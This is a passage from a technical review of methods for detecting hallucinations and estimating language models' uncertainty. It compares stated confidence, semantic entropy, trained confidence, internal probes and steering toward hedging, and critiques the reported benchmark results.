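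Several groups, including Xiong and colleagues, had already combined the two methods on models without long reasoning. An early system, Chen and Mueller's BSDetector (2023), averaged two scores. The first measured how well an answer agreed with several new answers to the same question. The second was the model's verdict on its own answer, scored 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for uncertain and 1 for correct.

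If a reasoning model compares several answers within one run, its final answers should vary less from run to run, while its stated confidence could reflect the alternatives it rejected. Del and colleagues tested this by running gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology. For the same number of tokens, self-consistency was much weaker with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained strong. Part of the difference arises because the same number of tokens allows more short runs than long ones, which gives self-consistency more answers to compare.

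Hiremath and Hiremath propose that long reasoning can also inflate stated confidence. In their account, the model settles on an answer early, and the rest of its reasoning mostly supports that answer because each new token depends on what came before. The argument then looks consistent, so the model states high confidence whether or not the first guess was right. Their proof that confidence grows this way assumes that the model never abandons its first guess, though they acknowledge that real models sometimes do.

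They tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B with 47 trick questions, allowing the model either no reasoning or about 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The model gave the same wrong answer to one syllogism with 100% confidence, both without reasoning and with a little. This fits the theory, but the overall calibration error does not. The theory predicts that the error falls at first and then rises, but it fell steadily from the shortest reasoning to the longest, from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015.

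The figures also conflict, because calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which Hiremath and Hiremath report was more than 25 points at every length. Only 574 of their 1,368 requests, some of them to a larger model, produced a usable response. It is therefore unclear whether longer reasoning inflates confidence. Even if it does, AUROC would not change if confidence rose by the same amount for every answer.

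### A benchmark with more kinds of task

The OpenHalDet benchmark covers summaries, code and the use of tools as well as questions and mathematics. Li and colleagues ran it in full on two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and drew five extra answers for the methods that need them. Averaging over the four models gives these AUROCs for some of its tasks:

| Method | Question answering | Mathematics | Summaries | Code |
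|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Probability that the model calls its own answer true | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing several answers is generally more informative than relying on stated confidence. This is true of SelfCheckGPT, which has a large lead in mathematics. But semantic entropy, which also compares several answers, did worse than stated confidence in question answering on three of the four models.

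On three of these four kinds of task, the best method was to measure the probability that the model calls its own answer true, which needed only one answer. The same models ranked their answers much less well when they had to write their confidence as a number, so they seem to have had useful information about their errors that the number didn't convey. But many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

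No AUROC in the main results is below 0.50, although many are within 0.01 of it. Methods that carry almost no information should score slightly below 0.50 about as often as slightly above. Li and colleagues may therefore have reversed any score that ranked answers backwards. This would make the weakest methods look a little better than they are and hide cases where a method was misleading.

### Combined scores trained on labelled answers

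Del and colleagues' combined score uses fixed weights, so users don't have to grade any answers first. Other systems learn how to combine their scores. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) describe a toolkit developed at CVS Health that takes a weighted average of several scores. Users can tune the weights on answers they have graded.

On several question-answering benchmarks, a tuned weighted average of the scores usually did better than any single score. Scores based on repeated answers or token probabilities consistently did better than those from a judge model, which rates finished answers. The judge could be the model that wrote the answer, but it gave its rating separately, so this isn't quite a test of confidence stated along with an answer. The ranking of the individual scores varied considerably between datasets, so Bouchard and Chauhan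 recommend tuning the weights for each use.

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain from combining scores. Its detector calculates 31 features from about 30 runs per question. The features include semantic entropy, the similarity of the answers' embeddings, whether a direct answer matches one reached by step-by-step reasoning, and whether the answer changes when the question is paraphrased. With Mistral 7B on seven datasets, the detector had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for a version of SelfCheckGPT.

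Much of this gap may have nothing to do with combining signals. The detector is a classifier trained on thousands of labelled answers, whereas semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT had no training at all. The test also pools datasets in which Mistral's error rate ranges from 27% to 85%. A score that knew only which dataset a question came from, and ranked questions by that dataset's error rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.78. (The calculation uses the dataset sizes in the paper, which add up to 6,017 although the paper gives the total as 7,617.)

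A trained classifier can use such differences if its features reveal which dataset a question came from. Bera and colleagues rescaled the features separately for each dataset, which removes differences in the features' averages across datasets but not necessarily every other clue to a question's source. When they trained and tested the classifier within one dataset at a time, so that knowing the dataset couldn't help, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 on yes-or-no questions to 0.75 on TruthfulQA, with an average of 0.63. They report within-dataset results only for their own detector, so how it compares with semantic entropy within a dataset is unknown.

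Bera and colleagues also found that a version with four features and five runs did almost as well as the full one (0.780 compared with 0.789 in the same test). None of the features is a stated confidence. The researchers suggest adding one in future work, especially for yes-or-no questions and questions with no answer, where Mistral often made up the same answer every time.

There is better evidence that a trained combination of scores can help when the scores measure different things. Phillips and colleagues combined semantic entropy with a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.34 to 0.54, and combining them improved detection on average on each of the three datasets. This method also needs labelled answers, and it requires access to the model's internals.

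### Why the rankings conflict

The best method can depend on the model, even when the questions are the same. On TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues found that semantic entropy did better than the classifier for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 compared with 0.813) but worse for Qwen3 4B (0.844 compared with 0.888). Many of the Qwen model's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, so that method could not rank them against each other.

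In *HalluScan*, a benchmark of four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy tended to rate right answers as slightly more uncertain than wrong ones. The small models tended to repeat common misconceptions while phrasing right answers in several ways. The paper reverses the score before comparing the methods. A user could do the same only after checking the score against answers already marked right or wrong.

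Goloburda and colleagues found that questions with several right answers weaken both methods, stated confidence even more than semantic entropy. The form of the answer also matters. Del and colleagues compared only final answers, most of them letters, so agreement was easy to check. For mathematics in OpenHalDet, the models wrote full solutions, and an entailment model had to decide whether two solutions meant the same thing. This may be why semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.56 there, although agreement is a good signal in mathematics when a program compares only the results.

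Which method does better can also depend on how many answers the model gives. In the humanities tasks, a single stated confidence did better than agreement between two answers and slightly worse than agreement among five. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one compares a single stated confidence with agreement between two answers and the other compares it with agreement among ten.

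The HalluScan benchmark compared models' ratings of their own claims, on a scale from 1 to 10, with agreement among five answers. Each of the four models answered 50 questions from each of three datasets.

| Method | All 600 answers pooled | Average over models and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own ratings | 0.688 | 0.627 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.638 | 0.686 |

The paper recommends the model's own ratings, which did better when all the answers were pooled. But pooling has the same weakness here as in BEACON. In one dataset 93% of the answers were wrong and in another only 2.5% were, so a score can do well just by differing between datasets. The other average gives a lot of weight to the dataset with 2.5% errors, which contained only five wrong answers. Neither figure is a good reason to prefer either method.

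The studies also disagree partly because they grade answers differently. Multiple-choice answers can be marked by letter, but free-text answers have to be judged. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to mark answers and left out cases where the tested model declined to answer. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as right if its embedding was similar enough to that of a reference answer, so a sentence that matched the reference except for a wrong date could easily be counted as right.

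Random marking errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5. If half the answers are right and the grader marks a random 10% of answers incorrectly, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 will score 0.78. This doesn't normally change which method comes first. But the order can change if the grader tends to accept certain kinds of wrong answer, such as a date that is one digit off, because this lowers the score of a detector that correctly flags those answers and raises the score of one that misses them.

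## Can one answer carry what repeated sampling would show?

Running a model ten times on the same question shows how widely its answers vary, but every new question requires another ten runs. If the model could learn from such runs to report this variation itself, the developer would need repeated runs only for training, and a single answer would then include a warning of a possible hallucination.

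Models don't report the spread of their answers unless trained to. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence for each of four options, only one of which could be right. The four numbers should add up to 100%, but their average total ranged from 135% to 315%, depending partly on how the researchers obtained the confidence. Totals were higher when the prompt presented the options as the model's own answers rather than the user's.

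### Why the spread of answers can match accuracy

Teaching a model to report how much its answers vary is useful only if that variation tracks accuracy, and nobody explicitly trains the model for that. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how the link could arise from the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. The loss at this stage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text.

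Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its most probable answer a 70% probability, summed over all phrasings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% and raising the other answers' probabilities in proportion would cut the loss by about 0.02 nats per question. Training should lead the model to make such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

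The rest of the explanation is a conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker claims. The conjecture is that training finds the improvements that are easy for the model to learn, and that this one is easy if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers would be distributed. The model needs that prediction because it has to start adjusting its probabilities at the first token, before the text makes clear which answer it will give.

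More than 650 experiments tested this on models from several families, drawing 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, whatever their size. Models with further training as chatbots were often overconfident. In one Mistral family, training on example answers did little harm to calibration, but preference training made it much worse. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics. It made base models underconfident on school problems, because their most common answer was almost always right even though many of the samples disagreed with it.

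Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict, from a school mathematics problem alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution better were also better calibrated. Reporting the spread of answers in advance therefore looks feasible when a model answers directly, but much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation.

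In a perfectly calibrated model, answers with a probability of 99% would be wrong only 1% of the time, so the model would make few consistent errors. Chat models make many, which fits the finding that later training damages calibration. But calibration is an average over many questions, and even a model that is well calibrated overall could make many consistent errors on a set of questions chosen for common misconceptions.

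### Training stated confidence on agreement scores

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state a confidence based on how often their answers agreed. They drew ten answers to each training question and trained the model to give the most common one, along with a confidence equal to how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If answers with 90% agreement were right 65% of the time, for example, the model would learn to state 65% rather than 90%.

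These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on three datasets together. It saw no questions from the last three datasets in training.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
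| TruthfulQA (misconceptions), new | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine), new | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law), new | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy stayed about the same, so the gains came from better confidence estimates, not better answers. On new subjects, the AUROC rose by only about 0.05, and the calibration error on TruthfulQA got worse. The GSM8K setting was also unusual. The calibration error there started at 0.75, and an overconfident model with an error that large can get at most a quarter of the problems right. GPT-4.1 mini does far better than that when it works through the problems, so it was presumably answering without working through them.

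In a second version, the model learned to state the raw share of matching answers. The AUROC hardly changed, but the calibration error on the three training subjects was 0.31, 0.40 and 0.25, compared with 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 in the first version. So training on agreement alone taught the model to rank its answers, but the calibration came from marking answers right or wrong. One would expect this if chat models repeat an answer more often than it is right.

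Steyvers and colleagues also gave the models pairs of questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons didn't improve the confidence the models stated for single questions, nor did the reverse work. If the models had learned a general way to estimate their own certainty, training on either task should have improved both.

Training GPT-4.1 mini on both tasks together raised the AUROC of its stated confidence on the three new subjects to 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66, and lowered its calibration error to between 0.13 and 0.15. Joint training also improved Llama's stated confidence, but its comparisons on new subjects were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone (0.66 compared with 0.69). The skill seems to depend partly on the form of the question, so a model trained to give percentages might not get better at choosing between "probably"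 and "certainly".

### Reading the spread from internal activity

If a program can read a model's confidence from the activity inside the network, the model needn't state it. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to do this. For each training question, they recorded the model's internal activity at one token while it gave its most likely answer. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict this label from the activity, so nobody had to mark answers right or wrong to train it. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model.

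On short answers, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well when given the activity at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, which supports the idea that a model can predict the spread of its answers in advance. Some of the highest scores came from BioASQ, where a probe can do well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, since these allow fewer different answers.

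To check that the probes responded to more than the type of question, Kossen and colleagues paired each TriviaQA question with a passage containing its answer. The average semantic entropy of Llama 2 7B fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, although it had been trained without such passages.

Kossen and colleagues also trained probes directly on whether answers were right. On questions from the datasets used in training, the two kinds of probe predicted errors about equally well. On other datasets, the entropy probes did better, by 2 to 10 points of AUROC depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on accuracy may learn which subjects the model is bad at, which doesn't help with new subjects. The entropy probes still did worse than drawing ten answers.

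A probe trained to predict entropy also inherits entropy's weaknesses. When the model repeats the same false answer to a question, entropy is low, so the probe learns to treat that question as safe. A probe that predicted entropy more accurately would miss these errors more consistently.

Later single-run detectors use the model's token probabilities instead of its internal activity. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* computes the entropy of the model's choice at each token, then takes the mean and the maximum over the answer. It compares both with the token entropies in a reference set of answers known to be right, and combines the results:

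score = √(share of reference tokens below the mean × share below the maximum)

If 60% of the reference tokens have a lower entropy than the answer's mean and 99% have a lower entropy than its maximum, the score is √(0.60 × 0.99), or 0.77. The maximum matters because averaging over a long sentence can hide high entropy at a single date. The paper reports that, across ten models and eight question sets, the score was statistically indistinguishable from methods that draw several answers. This doesn't show that the methods are equally good, and the score can still be high when an answer could be worded in several ways, even if the fact is not in doubt.

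In *Shed-Hd*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the sequence of token entropies, so that it could learn where in an answer the uncertainty occurs. They report that the network transferred to new datasets better than probes did, but they tested it on only one model, with a billion parameters.

### Adjusting the feature that governs hedging

A program can act on a probe's score, but a reader sees only the answer. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, tried to put the warning in the answer itself by changing how much doubt the model expresses. They first measured how far the model's wording already reflected the spread of its answers. A judge model rated the doubt expressed in each answer, and they compared these ratings with semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA,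 0.38 on real search queries and only 0.05 on PopQA.

The PopQA figure exaggerates the mismatch. Llama declined to answer 43% of those questions, and a model that says "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt but has a semantic entropy near zero. Ji and colleagues recognise this as an artefact of the measure. They are concerned with the opposite mismatch, in which the answers vary widely but each sounds certain. Many of those answers were hallucinations.

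A detector that used both measures had an average AUROC of 0.72 across three models and three datasets, compared with 0.67 for either measure alone. Part of that gain may come from the detector recognising refusals, which did not count as hallucinations.

To change the wording, they averaged the model's internal activity over the questions it answered with the most doubt and subtracted the average for those it answered with the least. The difference is a direction, much like the one that Kumaran and colleagues used to control refusals. Pushing the model's activity in that direction made its answers more hesitant, and pushing it the opposite way made them more assertive. A direction found with TriviaQA questions also worked on the other two datasets.

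The intervention pushes the model towards doubt only when its words express less uncertainty than its answers show. With both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the push is

strength = semantic uncertainty − expressed uncertainty

with a minimum of 0 and a set maximum. If the answers spread widely (0.8) but the wording is assertive (0.1), the strength is 0.7. If the model already hedges enough, nothing happens. These are the results, averaged over the three datasets:

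| Model | Wrong and confident, before | Wrong and confident, after | All wrong answers, after | Right, before → after | Declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 29.1% | 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% | 23.5% | 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

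Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, while accuracy dropped by one or two points. Before the intervention, nearly all wrong answers were confident. A little under half of the reduction came from wrong answers that the model now hedged. The rest came from fewer wrong answers overall, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. The method therefore produces at least as many refusals as hedges.

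Some of the effect doesn't depend on the hedging direction. When Ji and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B in a random direction, confident errors on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the hedging direction. The hedging direction had a clearer advantage on the other two datasets, where confident errors were 26.2% and 21.6%, compared with 35.2% and 28.8% for the random direction.

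The results in the table also rely on sampling, because the strength of the push depends on the measured spread of the answers. When probes predicted both kinds of uncertainty from the question instead, Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors fell from 32.4% to an average of 26.8%, a little over half the reduction achieved with sampling. This is the fairer measure of what one run can do. Neither version helps with an error that the model repeats every time, because the semantic uncertainty is then low and the strength of the push is zero.

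### What does a trained confidence track?

A model can instead be trained on whether its answers are right, rather than on how much they agree. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what this training teaches. They trained each of ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict its accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. A small set of added weights and a linear readout turned the model's internal activity into this prediction, a number between 0 and 1.

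Multiple choice made it possible to compute accuracy and agreement exactly, without sampling. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the right option. The measure of agreement was how concentrated its probabilities were:

concentration = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of options)

The two measures come apart when the model favours a wrong option, as in this invented example with four options, of which A is right:

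| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

The second row shows a consistent error. Confidence would be near zero there if it tracked accuracy, but as high as in the first row if it tracked how concentrated the answers are.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the readout's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.73 on topics held out of training, though the two figures come from different ways of obtaining the confidence. But on medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B's confidence correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high for questions it nearly always got right and also for many it nearly always got wrong.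 Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

In arithmetic, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy, compared with 0.84 for concentration. The held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a single digit, and the training had included harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction with similar numbers. The held-out topics in the other datasets, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, were much less similar to the training questions.

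To separate the effect of subject from that of distance from the training data, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every dataset. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy in arithmetic and concentration in science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, it tracked concentration on every dataset, including arithmetic. So arithmetic isn't simply a subject in which accuracy is easy to predict. They also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the closer confidence tended to be to concentration (correlation 0.49). This trend is clear but leaves most of the variation between questions unexplained.

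Their explanation is that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth. The concentration of its beliefs is available for any question, so the model learns to use it early in training and can apply it to any subject. It has to learn how accurate it is from examples, much as an outside observer might notice that it is good at subtraction and bad at long multiplication. When they placed the readout halfway through the network, it still tracked concentration but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The readout therefore wasn't simply copying the probabilities that the network computes at its end.

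Tracking concentration is also a sensible response to the training. Suppose 80% of the answers a model gives almost every time are right, and the model can't distinguish these from the errors it gives just as consistently. Its best prediction for all of them is then 80%. That prediction is calibrated on average, but it gives a consistent error the same score as a right answer. Good calibration on a new subject is therefore no evidence that a trained confidence will catch the errors that sampling misses.

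### Can this be squared with reports of transfer?

Several experiments have found that trained confidence remains somewhat useful on new subjects, including when the training covered mathematics and the test was on factual questions. This is compatible with what Yax and colleagues found, because an AUROC usually counts all errors together, and the model's answers vary on many of them. A model that had learned only to report how much its answers vary would rank those errors well on any subject, which would raise its overall AUROC. Entropy probes also outperform accuracy probes on new datasets, which fits this explanation.

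The comparisons between pairs of questions offer some further support. On the subjects used in training, GPT-4.1 mini improved by 0.12 at picking the question whose answers agreed more, but by only 0.05 at picking the one it answered correctly. The trained model's scores on the two tasks both average about 0.71, which doesn't support the claim by Steyvers and colleagues that it was better at picking the question with more agreement.

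But in Tan and colleagues' test, a classifier trained on right and wrong answers from one dataset detected consistent errors in another much better than average token probability did, and average token probability is closer to a measure of concentration. So something more than concentration must have carried over, at least between trivia and school science. Both results could hold if a weaker signal of accuracy exists alongside the stronger signal of concentration. Anyone who trains a model's confidence could check this by testing it separately on questions the model always answers the same way, which none of the transfer experiments did.

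It is harder to say how far the multiple-choice result applies to prose. A model that would name six different cities in answer to an open question might choose the same city every time from a list of four, because it can rule out the other three. Listing the options can therefore turn a varying error into a consistent one. Yax and colleagues also obtained the confidence before the model answered, so it couldn't reflect any information that the answer or the reasoning leading to it might have added. Their models didn't put the confidence into words, and the training left them unable to answer questions while the added weights were in place. A working system would have to switch those weights off to write the answer.

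In a paragraph, each claim has its own spread, so the model also has to attach each hedge to the right claim. The probes and the hedging direction have been tried only on answers no longer than a sentence. For whole paragraphs, the best evidence is still the experiment by Band and colleagues, whose trained model was well calibrated on trivia but much less so on subjects that its training didn't cover.
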